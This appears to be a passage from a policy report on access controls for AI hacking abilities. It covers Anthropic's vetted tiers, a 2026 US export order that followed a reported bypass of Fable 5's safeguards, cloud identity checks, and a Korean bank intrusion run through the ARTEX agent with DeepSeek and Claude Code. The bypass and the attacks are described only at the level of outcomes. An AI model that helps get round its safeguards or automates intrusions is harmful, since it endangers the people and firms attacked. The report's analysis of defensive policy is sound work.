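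VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws. The ledger is a poor measure of the whole project because it covers Anthropic's own reports and so appears to leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes exceed the ledger's total. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger had 202, and Anthropic says it misses patches that maintainers release without an announcement. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details.

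The findings are also somewhat overstated. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source code and rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

Even so, a shortage of people to check and repair flaws explains most of the delay. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through Claude Security. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

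### What a head start is worth

Supporters say the tiers give defenders months to close many security holes before attackers get equally strong models. Anthropic expected other developers to produce models with similar abilities within six to 12 months, according to SecurityBrief US. OpenAI had to delay its Astra model in August after it reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests, which suggests that the gap may be shorter among the leading companies. Open-weight models are some months behind the strongest ones.

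The value of a head start depends on how fast a defender can fix serious flaws. A company that has 400 and fixes 100 a month finishes in four months. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who handles them one at a time fixes about 13 in six months. If the project has 30 flaws, 17 are still open when attackers catch up. A head start therefore helps well-staffed companies far more than volunteers, even if both get the same model on the same day.

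The months of restricted access may help more by keeping Mythos from attackers than by giving it to defenders. Anthropic says many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and are worse at turning flaws into working attacks. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws any better than other models do. If he is even partly right, Mythos's biggest advantage is in exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do more than defenders.

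The break-even rule from the first section gives a rough idea of how long blocking attackers keeps working. Suppose Anthropic would catch half of all attacks on a public version of Mythos, and the best unmonitored alternative is a third as useful. The limit on the displaced share is then 0.5 ÷ 0.33, or 150%, so blocking can't increase total harm even if every attacker switches. Once the alternative is as good as Mythos, the limit drops to 50%. Blocking is therefore safest just after a big advance and needs review as the alternatives improve.

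Andrew O'Shei, a developer and teacher, makes the case for small defenders in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026). O'Shei accepts that restricting the model is practical and that a head start is welcome, but argues that the companies that can afford the compliance work depend on open-source code whose maintainers have no security budget. Those maintainers then have to deal with everyone else's automated discoveries.

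His point about money is weaker than it was in the spring, at least for Anthropic's lowest tier. A maintainer with a paid Claude plan can now apply for Defense Access. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, and it began free scans of open-source projects in October. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders.

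His point about workload has held up better. VulnCheck says that the free scans leave maintainers to work out which reports are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published. Letting more people into a tier would not help maintainers much, because they need somebody to check the reports and write the patches before the reports reach them.

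There is less evidence about what attackers did in the meantime. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. The head start may have worked, but attackers ordinarily ignore most flaws anyway. Nobody has compared organisations inside the tiers with similar ones outside, as researchers did with taxed and untaxed shares in France.

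### Sorting people by evidence

A uniform charge selects people by their willingness to pay, which poorly predicts how useful they are. Canada's message fee fell hardest on useful market makers, and France's tax did not make prices more accurate. In cybersecurity, a criminal may even be able to pay more than a volunteer.

Access tiers require things that are hard to get with money alone, such as a record of published security flaws or clients who will vouch for a firm. They should therefore separate legitimate users from attackers better than a price does. But they also favour people with formal credentials over people who do the same work without them, as Canada's exceptions for registered market makers did.

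Credentials are also based only on a person's past. A certified tester can take a bribe, and a thief can steal the tester's account, which is now more valuable than an ordinary one. These risks are the reason for the hardware keys, background checks and stored data. Anthropic's restricted products avoid part of the problem by limiting the model's output, so less depends on who the user is. The Oslo exchange similarly exempted orders that helped other traders, regardless of who placed them.

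In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies define the tiers and certify which systems belong in them. They argue that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, and that a developer who hosts its strongest models can monitor users and cut them off, unlike the developer of an open-weight model. They do not test any of this. Currently, Anthropic reviews applications itself, involves the US government only for the top tier, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

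## US limits on foreign users of AI models and cloud computing

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models, which are the same underneath, on Tuesday 9 June, but limited Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a process for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Developers could decline to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

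On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way its researchers had found around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A script that Willison (2026) had set up to message Fable 5 every minute stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

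On 26 June the department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models.

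### Why the government acted

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a summary of a Reuters report (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details and that it understood the concern to be the bypass.

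Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The report rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the bypass. These accounts are compatible, since officials would have worried more about a bypass if they thought a Chinese group was already using the model.

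Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

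If they are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done this work just as well with another model, possibly one that nobody was monitoring. By the break-even rule, the order may then have raised total harm. But Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that other models were just as capable, and its tests covered only what Amazon had demonstrated. The same safeguards also kept the public from using the rest of Mythos's hacking abilities, which weaker models could not match.

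### A rule the provider could not apply

An internet address gives a rough location, but it does not distinguish a French engineer in California from an American colleague in the same office. A passport would not always have shown who counted as foreign, because the export rules treat lawful US residents like citizens. Anthropic had begun asking only some users for identity documents two months earlier.

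Many people also use Claude without an account. Companies build it into sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic may know which company is paying without knowing which employee typed the question. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could either risk breaking the law or cut off all users.

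The rule depended on something the provider could not check, so it became a ban. The National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, had been using Mythos and was among those who lost access. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that organisations in about 15 countries had also received Mythos through Glasswing.

In the partial reopening on 26 June, Commerce exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. This worked because access depended on a list instead of nationality, and a provider can easily check whether a customer is on a list.

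The total ban did prevent the resale of access to the two models. If Anthropic had kept both running for Americans, resellers could have sold access to foreigners through American accounts, as they do for customers in China.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer does not receive the model itself, so there may be no release. The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. The essay counters that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version of a program as a release, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it.

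### Where users went

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, used OpenRouter data to track each model developer's share of the tokens users sent.

| Week in June 2026 | All models, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
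| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but its figures support a weaker claim. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the week of the order to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, while GLM's rose by about 2.1 trillion. Even assuming Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, its loss was about 1 trillion tokens, roughly half of GLM's gain.

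Anthropic's traffic also stayed above the 4.6 trillion of the week before Fable 5 came out. Many people who lost access to Fable 5 probably switched to another Claude model. Users who tried to reach Fable 5 got an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

The zeros for GLM are also misleading. The older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total, so the weekly shares appear to count only its successor, GLM-5.2.

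The release of GLM-5.2 is the main reason to doubt that the order caused the shift to Chinese models. Z.ai began rolling it out the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, so a strong and far cheaper model arrived just as Fable 5 disappeared. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June. But those models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had moved to them to cut costs.

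The order may still have had a lasting effect on customers who now worry that an American model could become unavailable overnight. The OpenRouter figures stop before Fable 5 returned, so they cannot show whether its users came back. They also do not separate misusers from other customers, and because they count tokens on only one platform, they leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

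### Checking who rents computing power

Identity checks can also apply to renting the computers that train and run AI models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing power over the internet to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. Resellers of their services, American or foreign, would have to do the same, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The companies would also have to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

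*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the department's rule on identity checks for cloud customers as proposed but not enacted. The department had still not finalised it in May 2026, two years after public comments closed, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks. VOVE ID thinks the rule could also cover companies that pass requests on to AI models. That seems unlikely, because the proposal concerns services on which customers can run software of their choosing, and these companies only send back the models' answers.

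Checks on large renters of computing could work because such renters are hard to hide. Renting 10,000 advanced chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $43 million, and few companies can supply that many chips at once. An identity bought for $30 would not make such an order plausible. The work is also hard to split between accounts, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly and usually need to be in the same data centre. Chatbot questions are easier to split, as the companies that distilled Claude showed.

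This argument applies to people who train large models. Someone who only runs an existing open-weight model needs far fewer chips and looks like any other small customer. The 2024 rule would require a provider to identify that person too, but a borrowed identity would probably be enough for an account that spends a few hundred dollars.

### Following the provider or the chip

American chip controls had the same kind of gap as Sweden's tax on brokers. They barred companies from shipping the most advanced chips to China but generally did not stop data centres in Southeast Asia or the Middle East from renting the same chips to Chinese customers, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Commerce Department did not regard cloud services as exports. It took the opposite approach to Fable 5 in June, at least as Anthropic understood the order.

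| Measure | What it follows | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales to China | The chip's destination | Renting chips abroad, smuggling |
| Cloud customer rule, proposed in 2024 | US providers and their resellers | Foreign providers with their own chips |
| June 2026 order | Two named models | Other models |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Use of the chip from a distance | Smuggling, Chinese chips, front companies |

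IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US research institute, cites reports that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The institute calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026, which implies that China gets the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in other ways. The reports are too uncertain to support a precise figure, but they suggest that renting is far more than a minor source of computing power for China.

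The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. The Senate's version covers only companies that rent out basic computing power. IAPS warns that a customer could instead train a model on a managed service, where the provider runs more of the system, much as Swedish bond traders moved to a substitute product. A separate bill from June would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). One of its sponsors said China should not be able to get around the controls by "renting what they can't buy".

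On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI firms and other restricted customers, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. A rule that applies to a chip wherever it is located is harder to avoid by switching data centres, provided the United States can enforce it on foreign owners.

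A Chinese company can still rent cloud computing through a subsidiary or a front company in a third country. Ownership checks help, but investors can keep their stakes below any fixed threshold. Five investors with 20% each would all be under the 25% limit in the 2024 proposal, so the provider would have to work out whether one of them controlled the company. Anthropic's 50% ownership rule has the same problem.

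If Chinese developers lost all 670,000 rented H100-equivalents and replaced a tenth of them with smuggled chips, they would need 67,000 H100s, or more than 8,000 eight-chip servers. Because somebody has to buy, ship, install and power those machines, this kind of displacement is slower and more expensive than opening another chatbot account.

But a smuggled chip is harder to control than a rented one. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can see who its customers are and cut them off, and the United States can put pressure on the owner. Once a chip is in a private data centre in China, American officials have no such influence. A ban on renting would therefore leave China with less computing power overall, but a larger share of it would be hidden from American officials.

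Rules on American hardware cannot stop Chinese developers from using Chinese chips. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, Chinese developers can already train a strong model without smuggling or renting American chips, though they might not be able to train as many models or do it as cheaply.

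## The 2026 South Korean bank intrusions and open-weight models

In late September 2026, three months after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, an attacker began using AI to break into South Korean financial firms. The attacker mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which those controls had never covered. Investigators later found the attacker's AI records, so this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can see which tools a misuser chose.

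### What the attacker took

Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers, including names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Two other banks noticed attempts but found no leaks. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) also reports a breach affecting 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026).

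One attacker may not be responsible for all 16. In early October, police were still examining whether a person or a group was behind them, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

The damage was small by Korean standards. A June breach at the streaming service Tving, for example, affected nearly 40 million users. The bank attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a loan-inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for employees, and does not seem to have reached the core banking systems. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security, told Lee that the attacks may have been a trial run for something larger.

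### ARTEX and the models behind it

Most of what is known about the attacks comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report by CrowdStrike, the American security firm that traced them. ARTEX is a free program that automates penetration testing, the mock attacks that companies order to find their weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer published it in 2026 with a warning not to use it on real systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

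ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user has to connect it to one. This attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, and ran some sessions on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and normally sends requests to Claude, but users can connect it to other companies' models.

News reports that the attacker "used Claude" are therefore ambiguous. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises a BleepingComputer article, notes that the article does not establish which model answered in the other Claude Code sessions. The model's identity matters because a company can monitor only the requests that reach its own servers.

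| Part of the attack | Model | Who could have seen the requests |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Probably a reseller, and the company running the model |
| Some Claude Code sessions | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai or another company running the model |
| Some Claude Code sessions | Grok 4.6 | xAI |
| Any other Claude Code sessions | Unknown, possibly Claude | Anthropic, if the model was Claude |

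Some of the requests would have looked suspicious to anyone following the account. The attacker asked Claude Code where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups trade in it. Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions about the case, and no provider appears to have said that it noticed the attacker.

### Why use a commercial product at all

ARTEX was free and nobody monitored it, but it needed a model to work. The attacker could have run an open-weight model privately, but CrowdStrike thinks they probably accessed DeepSeek through a resale proxy instead.

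The attacker's reasons for renting models aren't known, but convenience is the most likely explanation. Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the case, describes the attacker as relatively unskilled. When a reporter asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." Someone who needs that much help would probably rather rent a model than set one up. Using several models also helps if one refuses a request or does a job badly.

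The attacker's use of a reseller is harder to explain, because customers in China can buy DeepSeek directly. The reseller may have offered a discount or many models through one account. The attacker may also have wanted to stay anonymous, and an identity check would have displaced the misuse only in that case.

A stricter check on Claude would probably not have prevented these break-ins. At most, the attacker would have lost a useful assistant, since ARTEX did most of the work with DeepSeek. Anthropic's vetted tiers do not restrict access to DeepSeek, which is a Chinese model.

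### How CrowdStrike traced the suspect

CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single internet address. The server there ran ARTEX and had a public folder containing instructions for Claude Code. Those instructions included a second address, in Hong Kong, where more public folders held chat histories and settings. In one session, the user had asked for a CV as a security researcher and supplied personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China.

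The identification is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, the attacker had earlier given a birth date in 2007, which would make the person 19 at most. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter.

Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that an identity register of AI users would have worked no better, because this attacker was not hiding. She is probably right about this attacker. A passport check on the reseller's account would have given investigators the reseller's name, while the open folders contained the attacker's chats. But if another attacker buys directly from a provider and leaves no files behind, a verified account could be the only lead.

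On 8 October ARTEX's developer announced that there would be no further public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). English and Korean versions that other people had adapted from the code remained available. Open-weight models have the same problem, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from training its refusals away.

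### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Zhang (2026) cites this estimate in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated it. Researchers generally make such estimates by counting the months from when a closed model reaches a score on some test to when an open-weight model matches it.

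The lag depends on the test. In December 2025 DeepSeek published V3.2-Speciale, which it said beat OpenAI's four-month-old GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. But developers choose which results to publish, and a model can do well on tests that resemble its training while being less useful for long, messy jobs. The lag in usefulness is therefore probably longer than the lag in test scores.

In biology, open-weight models were already close to closed ones in August 2025. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on laboratory problems that require practical know-how. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could increase people's ability to use biology for harm,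 but still released the model.

That test may understate the gap, because models that all score close to experts have little room left to differ. Answering questions about an experiment is also easier than carrying one out. The result is more than a year old, and closed models have improved a great deal since.

Evidence on hacking is patchier. In Anthropic's June comparison, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, but the comparison covered only one narrow set of tasks. In the Korean attacks, one of DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper "flash" models was good enough to get a beginner into several poorly defended systems, but this doesn't show that it could have broken into a well-defended one.

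### What it costs to run one

The main hardware requirement is memory. People often compress an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to about half a byte each, which makes it slightly less accurate. The table's figures are based on that degree of compression and a rent of $2 an hour for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Parameters | Memory for the model | Hardware | Rent for one week |
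|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 10 GB | A good gaming PC | None |
| 120 billion (gpt-oss-120b) | 60 GB | One chip | $336 |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 500 GB | Eight chips | $2,688 |

An attacker can rent enough hardware to run one of the largest open-weight models for less than $3,000 a week. The 100,000-request attack in the earlier example cost $16,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. Renting is cheaper than paying per request only if the attacker keeps the chips busy, and the open-weight model is also weaker than Fable 5.2.

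Skill is a bigger obstacle than money for some people. Free software makes it fairly easy to run a small model on a PC, but running a very large one across eight chips takes some experience. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes more experience, although one skilled person can do it once and share the result. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, told Lee that some Chinese models have such weak safeguards that anyone can adapt them for malicious purposes.

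Most users can avoid all of this, because many companies run open-weight models and sell access by the token. The Korean attacker seems to have done something similar. These companies could monitor their customers as Anthropic does, so a misuser who moves to an open-weight model does not always escape monitoring. But if one company bans a misuser, that person can go to another company running the same model.

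### Which models criminals choose

In published cases, criminals have used both closed and open-weight models. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had run models on its own machines and had also used Cursor, a commercial programming tool. Like the attacker in the South Korean bank intrusions, the group seems to have chosen whichever tools suited the task.

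Other reports concern closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. A Japanese list of AI controversies, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *Anthropicが中国の国家支援ハッカーがClaude Codeで自律的なサイバー攻撃を行ったと発表し技術的な証拠を示さず批判された*, reports that security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no prompts or technical traces and for not explaining why it blamed China. The Information's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* describes hackers who used Claude and Grok to automate attacks on banks. These may be the Korean attacks rather than a separate case.

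CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its annual threat-hunting review that criminal activity aimed at cloud services had risen by 171%, and it listed the abuse of language models among the crimes. This probably means running models on a victim's account. A thief who does that avoids both the fee and the identity check, because the victim has already paid the fee and passed the check.

Even combined, such reports can't show which models criminals prefer, because each company sees only some of the misuse. Anthropic can detect misuse of Claude but not of a model running on somebody's own computer. A security firm sees the victims who hire it and the attackers who leave evidence. Both also benefit from publishing such reports, since a provider's report shows that its monitoring works and a security firm sells protection against the threat it describes.

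The bias can be large. Suppose that 100 criminals use AI, 40 of them through monitored commercial services and 60 on their own machines. The providers catch 20 of the 40, while security firms recover the records of three of the 60. The public then hears of 23 cases, 87% of which involve commercial models, although only 40% of the criminals use them.

The Korean records avoid part of this bias because they come from the attacker's servers and cover every tool on them. But they describe one person, and CrowdStrike found the records only because that person was careless. Careful attackers may be more likely to run their own models.

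### What a shorter lag does to friction

Friction on a closed model can keep an ability away from misusers only until an open-weight model has it too. If a provider requires identity checks for a new hacking ability for two years, and open-weight models catch up after one, honest users are inconvenienced for 24 months but the check protects against misuse for only 12. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the same inconvenience brings only six months of protection. By the break-even rule, the check could then increase harm.

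A shorter lag gives defenders less time to patch, which weakens the usual argument that even a few months give them time to do so. If a company fixes half of its remaining flaws every three months, about 6% are still open when attackers catch up after 12 months, 25% after six months and 50% after three.

Supporters of open-weight models add that defenders can use them too, and that more people can look for flaws. Zhang doubts that this offsets the benefit to attackers, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to cover them all. AI tools also still make enough mistakes that defenders hesitate to rely on them in important systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to think attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

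The length of the lag would have made little difference to the Korean firms. Meyers said that "no security and poor hygiene" on the supporting systems had let the attacks succeed, and that companies that tested only their central banking system had left the others exposed. CrowdStrike sells security services, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the attacker's route supports it. The attacker used a cheap model to find weaknesses that the firms could have fixed long before. After the attacks, the authorities told financial firms to check every system that outsiders could reach for missing or inadequate access controls.

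## How far evidence from taxed trading applies to AI misuse

Economists who study share taxes can follow millions of trades, so their evidence on friction is far better than any that exists for AI. Investigators know which models the Korean bank attacker used, for example, only because the attacker left chat histories in public folders. How far the trading evidence applies to AI misuse depends on how similar the two cases are.

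The table pairs each part of a taxed market with its nearest counterpart in AI.

| Share trading | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Number of requests | One request can do more harm than a million others |
| Exchange or broker | Provider, cloud company or resale proxy | The detour is often cheaper than the official route |
| Untaxed instrument, such as a derivative | Open-weight model | The model is usually weaker than the one it replaces |
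| Short-term speculator | Misuser | A provider can read what the misuser asks for |
| Price efficiency | Useful work, such as defence and research | Nobody measures the work that friction prevents |

Fees and identity checks on AI can unintentionally prevent useful work, much as a trading tax can make prices less accurate. France's tax drove out some short-term traders but left prices no more accurate. An identity check would fail in the same way if it kept out a few hackers but also so many defenders that software ended up no safer. Economists can test whether prices have become more predictable, but there is no similar test for a software flaw that stays open because a volunteer refused to send in a passport scan.

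The damage to honest users should spread less in AI than in trading. Traders need others to trade with, so in France even high-frequency traders who owed almost no tax traded less. Claude works just as well for a programmer after scammers leave. The losses fall on honest users whom the check puts off and on people who depend on their work, so on this point friction looks better in AI than in finance.

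### Why a fall in volume can mislead

The supposed harm of speculative trading comes from millions of trades that each do almost none, so total volume is a reasonable first measure of whether a tax has worked. Volume is a less suitable measure for AI misuse, because a handful of successful attempts can do most of the harm.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 990 do one unit of harm each and ten do 1,000 units each, for a total of 10,990 units. If a small fee deters 900 of the 990 and none of the ten, the number of misusers falls by 90% but harm falls by only about 8%. A vetting process that stopped only five of the ten would cut harm by about 45%, though the number of misusers would barely change.

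Estimates of how much a tax reduces share trading are a poor guide to AI misuse, because they predict the fall in total activity but not who will leave. The people who do the most harm with AI are probably among the least sensitive to price, so a uniform fee would reduce misuse by less than these estimates suggest. Checks aimed at a few dangerous abilities may reduce it by more.

### When low revenue is good news

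Revenue can also be a misleading measure of whether a tax works. Bivens, the chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues in *Taking Financialization Seriously* that a tax can succeed while raising little money. A carbon tax is meant to cut emissions, so it has succeeded if people stop burning fuel and it no longer raises money. Bivens wants a 0.25% tax on American share trades, along with taxes on other transactions. These would eliminate at least half of current financial transactions and perhaps more than 80%. If they then raised less than forecast, Bivens would conclude that people had given up more low-value trades than expected.

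A fee on AI that raised no money would be a success if scammers had given up rather than moved elsewhere.

Sweden's bond tax raised only a small fraction of the revenue forecast. Investors had moved to untaxed contracts, so most of the shortfall doesn't show whether they had stopped speculating. Bivens would set tax rates so that nobody gained by switching between instruments, but Campbell and Froot thought this was impossible for shares and options.

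The Milan exchange's charge on excess orders also raised almost nothing, but little trading moved to rival exchanges, and some of the orders that disappeared had probably been useful. A charge can raise little because harmful activity stopped, because useful activity stopped, or because either moved elsewhere. A provider whose fee on security requests raised little would still have to find out which of these had happened.

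### Substitutes that are worse, and one that was deadlier

The strongest reason to expect friction to work better in AI than it did in finance is probably that the substitutes are worse. An investor can copy a share's gains and losses almost exactly with a contract for differences, but a hacker who loses access to the strongest model usually has to use a weaker one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and resellers often deliver something weaker than they advertise.

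Evidence from taxed trading applies to AI misuse only when the task needs the strongest model. A small DeepSeek model was good enough for attacks on poorly defended Korean systems. The strongest models' advantage is also shrinking because open-weight models keep improving.

A substitute can serve the user less well and still be more dangerous to other people, or to the user too. The painkiller OxyContin is the best-documented case. It contains the opioid oxycodone, which a whole pill releases over twelve hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the full dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The price stayed the same and patients who swallowed the pill whole noticed little, so the change was an obstacle almost entirely for misusers.

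Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, after the drug was reformulated to make it harder to abuse, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). But deaths involving heroin more than tripled over the same years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

Other things also changed around 2010, including prescribing rules. The new pill should have had the largest effect where misuse had been most common, so Alpert and colleagues compared states with high and low misuse. Before 2010 the two groups had nearly identical heroin death rates. Afterwards the rate rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage point by which the new pill cut OxyContin misuse was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000, which would explain up to 80% of the national increase by 2013. Total overdose deaths did not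 change.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) found in monthly data that heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. The increase was larger where heroin had been easier to get. The paper estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

A survey of 153 OxyContin users, which Alpert and colleagues cite, suggests that this did not require everyone to switch. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin, or about 23% of the sample. Only 3% had stopped abusing drugs. The sample came from treatment programmes and isn't representative, but the result fits the break-even rule from the first section, that a modest displaced share is enough to cancel the benefit if the substitute is much more dangerous.

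Some researchers doubt that the pill was the main cause of the move to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the findings mixed and points to studies that date the move to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise from 2007, but argue that it can't explain such a sharp break in 2010.

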